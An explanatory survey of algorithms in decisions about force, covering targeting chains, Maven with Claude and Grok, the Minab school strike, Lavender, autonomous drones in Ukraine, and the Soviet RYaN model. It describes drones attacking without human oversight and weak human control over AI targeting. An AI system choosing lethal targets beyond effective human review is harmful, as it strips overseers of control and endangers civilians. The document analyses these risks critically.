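# Algorithms in military and political decisions, and the risk of AI-driven escalation

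## How algorithms enter decisions about the use of force

Armed forces and governments use algorithms, meaning procedures that a computer carries out step by step, to sort surveillance data, spot possible threats, find targets and draft advice. Algorithmic decision-making is the use of such procedures to make a decision, or to produce assessments, rankings or options that inform people's decisions. Computers were already sorting radar tracks for air defence in the 1950s, before the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Software now also labels objects in satellite images, translates intercepted messages and writes summaries for commanders. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, several countries already use such AI tools in military operations.

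Most of these uses are far removed from any decision to go to war, but they can still influence one, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

### One incident, from sensor to head of government

Suppose two neighbours, State A and State B, are at peace but dispute a stretch of their river border. One night eleven lorries pull up at a disused depot on B's side. They carry sections of a temporary bridge for an army exercise, but nobody in A knows that.

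The first algorithm *detects* changes. A's satellites and drones deliver more pictures than its analysts can look at, so software compares each new picture with older ones of the same place, and it flags lorries at a depot that used to be empty. A second program *classifies* the objects in the picture and labels three of the long, covered loads as rocket launchers. Then a phone at the depot sends a text message, which a translation program translates as "we launch at dawn". The message could be about a bridge, which military engineers also "launch", but A's analyst has only the translation to go on. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of a fictional strike in a war already under way, a similar message is machine-translated as "launching soon" and triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

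The next step is *prediction*. A's intelligence service feeds the labels, the message and several years of records on B's army into a model that estimates the chance of an attack in the next two days. The estimate rises from 5 to 60 per cent. Such tools exist. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested machine-learning systems to predict an adversary's attacks.

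At military headquarters, a planning tool *ranks options* by estimated cost and risk. A could protest, move a brigade, jam B's radios or strike the depot. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expected machine learning to help compare the risks of competing choices, forecast likely outcomes and process large amounts of data quickly. An official then asks a language model to *draft advice* for the head of government by cutting forty pages of reports down to one. That page includes the three launchers but omits the classifier's low confidence in one of them, which was on page 31 of the original.

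Meanwhile an air-defence battery on A's bank *responds automatically* to anything unidentified that crosses the river at low altitude. It shoots down a small drone that B's engineers were using to film the bridge site, before anyone in A's capital has decided anything.

The head of government now has a page that presents pictures, an intercept and a forecast as signs of an attack. These signs are much less independent than they look, because the launcher labels and the translated message raised the forecast. The planning tool then put a strike near the top because of the forecast. An error made near the sensor can reach the head of government this way, with less written evidence at each step that anyone doubted it.

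### Three kinds of software, and how they fail

The programs in such a chain work in different ways. Rule-based software follows conditions that engineers wrote down, such as treating an object as hostile if it crosses the river, flies below 500 metres and sends no friendly identification signal. It typically fails when it meets something the engineers did not foresee, such as a camera drone, and it fails the same way every time. A machine-learning classifier learns from many examples that developers have labelled. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, and it then scores new cases by their likeness to the examples. It becomes unreliable when the examples are poor or mislabelled, or when new cases differ too much from them. *AI and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, a law article, describes AI with flawed training data as "brittle" in unfamiliar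 surroundings, a problem known as distributional shift. A classifier that learned to recognise launchers from pictures of a summer desert may do badly with bridge sections under wet tarpaulin. A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, learns from vast amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and it writes its answers by making such predictions repeatedly. It typically fails by producing fluent, plausible statements that are false.

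Erskine and Miller go further and argue that language models "always make things up", and that the result sometimes matches reality. This is a fair warning about the basic mechanism, but it is too sweeping as a description of current models, which developers also train on problems with checkable answers and connect to search and other tools. However, nobody can check a model's answer about B's intentions before dawn.

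Even a good classifier can mislead when the objects it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers, and that one in a thousand vehicles near the border is a launcher. For every thousand vehicles, it will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. An officer who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" will probably not expect so many false alarms.

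### Decision support, delegation and the loop

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal authority to decide. The Australian Army Research Centre says these tools analyse data, identify patterns and suggest actions. Delegation means letting a system act within preset limits without a human decision in each case. A's forecasting model is decision support, while A's air-defence battery acts under delegation.

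Decision support differs only in degree from systems that act without human approval. In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a recommendation on a screen, shown with a confidence score of 0.94, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. This is decision support, because nothing happens unless the first officer agrees. But that officer has time to check very little of what lies behind the recommendation, and most of the deciding has already happened in the software.

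Delegating a decision to software can also leave part of it to people. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Bode writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that such weapons usually operate with human approval, but that reports from Ukraine describe some that strike without it in the last stage of flight. Even then, a person chose to send the weapon, and roughly where. In both examples, people make part of the decision and software determines the rest, in proportions that differ and can change over time. Erskine and Miller point out that once armed forces build decision-support tools into their command-and-control systems, the channels through which orders pass, it becomes technically feasible to automate the next step as well.

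Military writers describe a person's role in a system's decisions in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves, so A's battery cannot fire at B's drone until an officer presses a button. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can only intervene to stop it, so the officer has a few seconds to prevent the shot. With the human *out of the loop*, the system runs without oversight after setup, and the officer learns of the shot afterwards. These terms do not describe how well the person judges. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, can weaken human control even when a person must approve each action.

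### From the battlefield to the war-room

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned weapons and targeting tools, such as the American system Maven and the Israeli system Lavender. Erskine and Miller want attention to move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room", where leaders make resort-to-force decisions. These are decisions on whether and when a state starts using armed force, as distinct from decisions on how to fight a war that has already begun, such as which target to engage.

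International humanitarian law governs the conduct of war. For the decision to start one, *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded* (2024), published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. The Charter's exceptions are self-defence, under Article 51, and military action that the Security Council authorises under Article 42. So if A strikes the depot, it will have to argue that it was defending itself, and its evidence for an imminent attack will be the output of the chain of software.

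Erskine and Miller see two routes by which AI could affect whether a war starts. The first is automated self-defence, in which a state in effect lets a machine start the fighting under certain conditions. Their examples are encounters between unmanned underwater or aerial vehicles and automated replies to cyberattacks. They also cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which two states' underwater vehicles end up fighting, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot. The second route is decision support, in which AI gives leaders predictions and recommendations, but the leaders make the final decision on whether to use force. In the border case, the battery is an example of the first route, and the page on the head of government's desk is an example of the second.

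In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller judged in 2024 that AI systems already had a limited and indirect influence on decisions to start wars, and that a more direct influence was inevitable. Two years later, they give three reasons for that forecast: AI has spread through other fields of decision-making, states feel they must match their rivals, and large technology companies now sell to defence ministries. They also concede that the forecast remains speculative. Their reasons may not be enough to make direct influence inevitable, since a government could buy every available forecasting tool for its intelligence analysts and still keep the tools out of cabinet discussions. The indirect influence is easier to accept, because intelligence services use AI to collect and sort information, and a leader who never consults a chatbot may still read reports shaped by several algorithms.

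### Escalation and the ladder

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. For example, one country's officers may see the destruction of a small drone as routine border policing, while another country's government sees it as the start of a war.

Strategists sort escalation by intent. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line hoping to gain an advantage, as Germany did in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare to break Britain's supply lines. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as a major step. In the autumn of 1950, for example, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea while American leaders discounted the chance that China would step in, and China entered the war. Accidental escalation comes from an act that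 no responsible authority intended. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, and the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night.

A's battery is hard to classify under this scheme. Its firing was deliberate in the sense that officers chose the rule it followed, but nobody chose this particular shot.

Incidents of this kind do not usually end in war. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that fighting has seldom broken out without policymakers' authorisation. An incident can worsen a crisis while leaders still control the decision to go to war. This history is a reason for calm, but it comes overwhelmingly from crises in which people, not software, monitored events and sorted the information.

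The best-known picture of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out in his book *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn called the lowest rung an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to The Harvard Crimson's review (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal to destroy as much as it can. Nuclear weapons first appear at rung fifteen, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, counts almost thirty ways of using them from there upwards. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war might develop in steps, with places to stop.

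He also warned against reading too much into the ladder. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that he meant it as an aid to understanding crises, not as a rigid template for every one. It suits deliberate escalation best, because it treats each step as a choice. It also assumes that the two sides roughly agree on which rung they are on, and A and B do not agree after the loss of the drone. Ladders are still useful for comparing very different kinds of moves, and researchers use them to score simulated crises.

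Software shortens the time between the first sign of danger and a recommended response, and leaders may feel they must decide at that pace. People under such pressure check less of the software's output. When a rival state relies on similar systems, each side's automatic or partly checked moves become warning signs to the other, which in the extreme case could set off what some writers call a flash war.

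## Algorithms in the choice of military targets

Armed forces use algorithms most heavily in wartime, when they have to decide what to strike. The evidence for this is uneven. Officials have confirmed that certain systems exist and described them in general terms, but nearly all the detail on how people use them comes from reporters, who mostly quote unnamed soldiers and officials. A system's contribution to any one strike usually has to be inferred.

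### What software does at each stage

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the sequence of collecting data, identifying and approving a target, striking it, and assessing the result. Armed forces divide this sequence differently. Airwars divides its fictional strike into six stages, and software can play a part in each.

During *data collection*, software searches recordings for changes, as it did with the lorries in the border case. One such tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary pictures of a place. If it reproduces a new picture badly, the picture probably contains something unusual. Most unusual things are harmless, and the program may flag a street market as readily as a military build-up.

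*Surveillance* means watching a place or a person over time. Analysts can draw a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around a building and have software log every phone that crosses it.

*Identification* determines what an object is or who a person is. In Airwars' story, software uses telecoms records to match a phone to a 30-year-old man, then rates from 1 to 10 how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. He gets a seven, just enough for the system to class him as a member. About 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts belong to that army, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times in recent weeks. A baker who delivers to the barracks might get the same score. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it.

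When the target is a building, such as a headquarters, a planner often starts from a database entry that gives its coordinates and purpose. No classifier then has to recognise the building, so the identification is only as accurate as the last update to the entry.

*Selection* covers ranking the targets, matching each one with a weapon, estimating the harm to civilians and getting approval. Software can sort the list, propose the weapon and draft the paperwork. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), British doctrine provides for a lawyer at this stage to advise on whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser to advise on whether it should happen at all. A lawful strike may still alienate an ally or a local community, and a ranking by military value will not reflect that risk unless someone has built it in.

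During a strike, guidance software steers the weapon to its coordinates or, in some drones, keeps the camera locked on an object in the last seconds of flight. Afterwards, software compares images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage, which helps commanders decide whether to strike again.

### Maven, from drone video to the war with Iran

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained classifiers to label vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google did some of this work, but after thousands of its employees protested, it announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analytics company, later built the Maven Smart System, which does much more than label video.

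Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies largely on unnamed officials. The inputs include satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026). Maven uses them to classify possible targets, recommend weapons and assemble strike packages, plans that pair targets with the forces to hit them.

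Officials had confirmed the use of such tools in combat well before the war with Iran. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions.

Maven is fairly poor at identifying targets. Military Times puts its rate of correct identification at roughly 60 per cent, based on Defense Department data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time. Maven's appeal is that it works quickly and requires fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in 2024 that the same corps had used Maven to match, with about 20 people, the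 output of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison is based on exercises, and it measures output rather than the share of targets that were correctly identified.

By 2026 Maven also contained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Washington Post had reported in March that Maven and Claude helped to plan the attack on Iran, which began on 28 February, and that the system proposed targets with precise locations. Summers also relies on the Post's reporting when he states that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets, so these accounts are not fully independent. AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the US government dropped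 Anthropic as a supplier at the end of February, in a dispute over limits on military use, but had to acknowledge in March that its forces were still using Claude in the war. The acknowledgement does not establish what they used it for.

Soon after the war began, the military spoke in general terms of "leveraging a variety of advanced AI tools" to go through large amounts of data in seconds, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* paraphrases Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, as saying that the tools helped personnel process information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His account describes decision support with a human in the loop, but does not specify how long anyone spent on each target.

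US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had drawn up the list beforehand, so the pace of the strikes does not show how quickly decisions were made. In past conflicts, staff took hours to compile lists of proposed targets and assess how well they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. It is unclear how many of the targets the software proposed. Military Times writes that it generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in that first day, so many may have come from elsewhere.

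### The sworn statement about Grok

The most specific official figures come from a lawsuit about air pollution in Mississippi. The civil-rights organisation NAACP had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power the data centres behind its model, Grok. On 15 June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on why the military needs Grok.

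In the memorandum supporting the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), government lawyers cite the declaration for two claims about Grok. The first, from paragraph 6, is that Grok, working through Maven, enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during the campaign against Iran, which the US calls Epic Fury. The second, from paragraph 4, is that Grok is one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both Secret and Top-Secret networks.

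Stanley himself credited "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows" with the 2,000 targets, according to Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, and AFP also attributes them to Maven. He also praised the efficiency that Grok made possible. But the lawyers credited a single model with what he had attributed to the larger system, which had originally run on Claude. The "frontier workflows" may have used Claude, Grok or both over those four days.

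Stanley was also writing in support of keeping xAI's electricity on, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. Common Dreams points out that he identified none of the 2,000 targets. His declaration is strong evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok inside Maven and that Maven played a large part in the campaign, but weak evidence of how many targets either system found.

### The school in Minab

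On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though press accounts have often called it a girls' school. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor revised the toll to 156, including an unborn child.

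The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. But the US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the database used for targeting.

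The account of how that entry was handled in February 2026 comes mainly from officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault at the outset, which left less time for finalising targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system returned it among the recommended targets for the first day. The site then passed through the remaining stages of review. The officials said some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

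Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews, which include mapping the civilians near a target, were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans rather than AI were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to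 attack the school. These accounts seem right, though incomplete. A typed list with the same outdated entry could have led to the same strike.

The software may still have made the mistake harder to catch. When staff spent more hours on a target list, one of them might have looked at a recent picture of the site. Staff who believe that a program checks for old data also have less reason to check for it themselves. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. If that is true, such a check was technically feasible, but nobody had added it to the system before Minab.

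The government has published no account of AI's role in the attack. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. In July, more than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final account. President Trump said that month that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,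 critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress the same week that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for several months, officials say. Hegseth's advisers want to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate contain provisions to force its release. Until the report is released, the link between Maven and the school strike rests on consistent but anonymous testimony.

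### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's best-known targeting systems are the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which, according to the people who described it, marks individuals.

In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, the Israeli military wrote on its website that a system called the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said earlier that year that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. Both statements are on the record, but they come from people with an interest in the system's reputation.

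Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It drew on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to the officers, the system used data on people Israel already knew to be members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to learn which features they shared, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. It then searched surveillance data on nearly everyone in Gaza for the same features and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.

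Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a person counts as a militant. If commanders lower it from, say, 90 to 80, the list gets longer, and the people added are on average less likely to be militants. The officers said that the threshold moved with the demand for targets, and that at its peak the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One source said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A system trained on such examples would also tend to mark police and civil defence workers.

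According to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, an error rate of about 10 per cent. After this check, roughly two weeks into the war, the army authorised officers to use the lists widely. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would contain some 3,700 people with no such affiliation. This figure is a rough guide, because the list changed over time and the army did not strike everyone on it. It also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation.

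One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. At that speed, a single analyst could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man had entered his family home. In the first weeks of the war, the sources said, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. The army's commanders set these limits, not an algorithm, and the limits probably contributed more to the number of civilian deaths than the classifier's mistakes did.

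The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in the reports as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and of the army's own directives.

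A recorded lecture, reported by the Guardian in April 2024, makes this denial hard to accept in full. At Tel Aviv University in 2023, an officer who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, explained how his team had searched for Hamas members in 2021. They started with known members, worked out who was close to them and which features mattered, ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the decisions. Israel had therefore used the technique, but the size of the lists, the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent come only from the six officers, and no published document confirms them. The officers served in the units concerned and contradicted their own army's account.

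### Ukraine and Russia

Both sides in Ukraine use software at two very different points, in the shared picture of the battlefield and inside the weapons themselves.

Ukrainian troops use Delta, a digital map that combines drone video, satellite pictures and soldiers' reports. A related program, Avengers, searches video for Russian equipment and, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, detects up to 12,000 items a week. This figure counts detections, so it may well include the same tank several times. Palantir also supplies software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that the company is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. In all these cases a person decides whether to fire.

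Electronic warfare has driven the move to put targeting software in the weapons themselves. A pilot steers an attack drone over a radio link, and jammers near the front cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone stores what the object looks like, searches for it in every new frame of video and adjusts the course until impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that such automation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Both armies want the technology because of these gains.

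With terminal guidance, a pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is lost nobody can call off the attack if a civilian approaches. It is a bigger step to let the drone search an area and choose its own target. The best public evidence that this has happened is an October 2023 New Scientist report on the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone. Its maker said that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that Ukrainian forces had already used it on a small scale to attack without human oversight. The maker should know how its drone has been used, but it also has a commercial interest in promoting it.

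The strongest claim that Russia uses algorithms to choose targets comes from its enemy, Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and described the small AI computer it had found on board. Wreckage can show that a drone had the hardware for this, but neither wreckage nor video of the impact can show whether a particular drone chose its own target or flew to one that a pilot had marked.

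Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. This is a practical reason to keep a pilot involved, apart from any ethical one, but only as long as recognition remains this poor.

### China

China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no combat records to examine. The evidence consists mostly of purchasing documents, research papers and doctrine. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET reviewed 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military bodies awarded in 2020. The uses they found included intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance of equipment, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles.

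More recent reports concern language models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to gather and process intelligence. A second Reuters investigation, in October 2025, found procurement notices that mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek. It also described a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. This figure comes from the system's own developers and is little evidence that the assessments were any good. The documents establish intent and spending, but they do not show that a Chinese commander relies on any of these tools today.

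### The systems compared

| System | Function | Who formally decides | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US) | Merges data, proposes and ranks targets, recommends weapons | Commanders | Strong for its use in combat, from officials on the record; moderate for its part in the Minab strike, from anonymous officials |
| Claude inside Maven | Reportedly ranks targets and drafts legal justifications | Commanders | Strong for its use in the war with Iran; moderate for its tasks, from press reports |
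| Grok inside Maven | Supports targeting workflows | Commanders | Strong for its use, from a sworn declaration; weak for its share in the 2,000 targets |
| Gospel (Israel) | Recommends buildings and structures | Intelligence officers and commanders | Strong for its existence and purpose, from the Israeli military |
| Lavender (Israel) | Reportedly scores individuals as suspected militants | Intelligence officers and commanders | Moderate: six insiders and a recorded lecture on the method, against an official denial |
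| Delta and Avengers (Ukraine) | Shared battlefield map; detection of equipment in video | Commanders and drone or artillery crews | Strong for their use; weak for the weekly count, which comes from the ministry alone |
| Drones with terminal guidance (Ukraine, Russia) | Follow a marked object after the radio link fails | The pilot, who marks the object | Strong for their use; moderate for hit rates |
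| Drones that select their own targets (Saker Scout, V2U) | Search an area and attack what they recognise | Whoever launches the drone | Weak to moderate: a maker's statement and an adversary's analysis of wreckage |
| Chinese planning and recognition tools | Intelligence analysis, target recognition, comparison of scenarios | Not publicly documented | Moderate for purchases and research; none for use in combat |

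## Algorithms in political decisions about threats, diplomacy and war

Outsiders know much less about what software contributes to leaders' decisions on war, sanctions or negotiations than about its role in air strikes, which leave wreckage, witnesses and sometimes a lawsuit. Governments often keep the minutes of cabinet discussions secret for decades. The best-documented case of software informing such decisions is more than forty years old, and historians still disagree about it.

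### RYaN, a computer score for the danger of war

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told the ruling Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo agreed, and the model went into operation in 1979. The main source is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that remained top secret until 2015. The board conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it did not have the model's data, and the report qualifies many details with "reportedly". The report calls the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", though most historians write RYaN.

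The model held 40,000 weighted items of data. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War.

The program used these data to calculate a single rating of Soviet power, on a scale that fixed the power of the United States at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 from a first strike, a surprise nuclear attack meant to cripple its ability to hit back, although they would have preferred 70. If the rating fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive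 Soviet attack within a few weeks of the rating falling below 40. However, the Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared for such a case.

The scale measured relative power, so the Soviet rating could fall because American companies built better computers, even if neither side had moved a missile. It did not measure whether American leaders wanted a war. KGB analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack, and because the model was built on that assumption, adding more data could not test it. The low ratings may still have reflected a real weakness. American simulations in the style of the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their war aims.

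The Politburo reportedly received results every month. By 1984 the rating had dropped to 45, five points above the threshold. The Board suspected that such a number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it could not establish how much the model influenced their thinking.

KGB officers abroad also collected signs of an approaching attack. In February 1983 headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The signs eventually included blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington. The London officers who worked on this did not believe an attack was near, but they sent what they could find. In March 1984 they cabled a British newspaper story about a cruise-missile exercise as a top-priority message "of strategic importance".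 Headquarters praised another report, on a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting.

The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Even harmless items from open sources ended up in the database. Better software would not have solved this problem, because the people who supplied the data knew what their superiors expected to find.

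### Able Archer, and what historians dispute

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year they tried new procedures and moved their forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Moscow ordered KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of US bases. Soviet air units stopped all flights except reconnaissance for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. According to US intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs on board.

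The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. US intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war. The American officers in charge did not raise their own alert in response. The Board writes that they acted on instinct because nobody had told them what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), rejects the idea that RYaN brought the world close to nuclear war. He uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to show that RYaN was still a research project in its early stages. A month before the Able Archer exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The list of indicators was not final until 1986. East Germany's spy chief, Markus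 Wolf, considered RYaN a waste of time. The claim that it raised the alarm during Able Archer comes from a single source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for the British. Miles also points out that Soviet leaders' otherwise candid memoirs do not mention the exercise.

Others think the danger was real. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) rejects the phrase "non crisis" and describes the confrontation as an example of hair-trigger thinking. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, concludes from State Department documents released after Miles's article that the superpowers came closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, publish East German files that give some support to each side. The KGB created 300 posts for RYaN, which suggests it took the program seriously, but East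 Germany's systematic collection began only in 1985. No RYaN report from November 1983 has surfaced.

The Board and Miles may disagree partly because the name "RYaN" refers to two different systems. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 study by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program several years old to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing. This program could be the model that rated Soviet power, while the unfinished project in Miles's archives could be a newer system for processing hundreds of warning signs. If so, the Board and Miles could both be right about whether "RYaN" was running.

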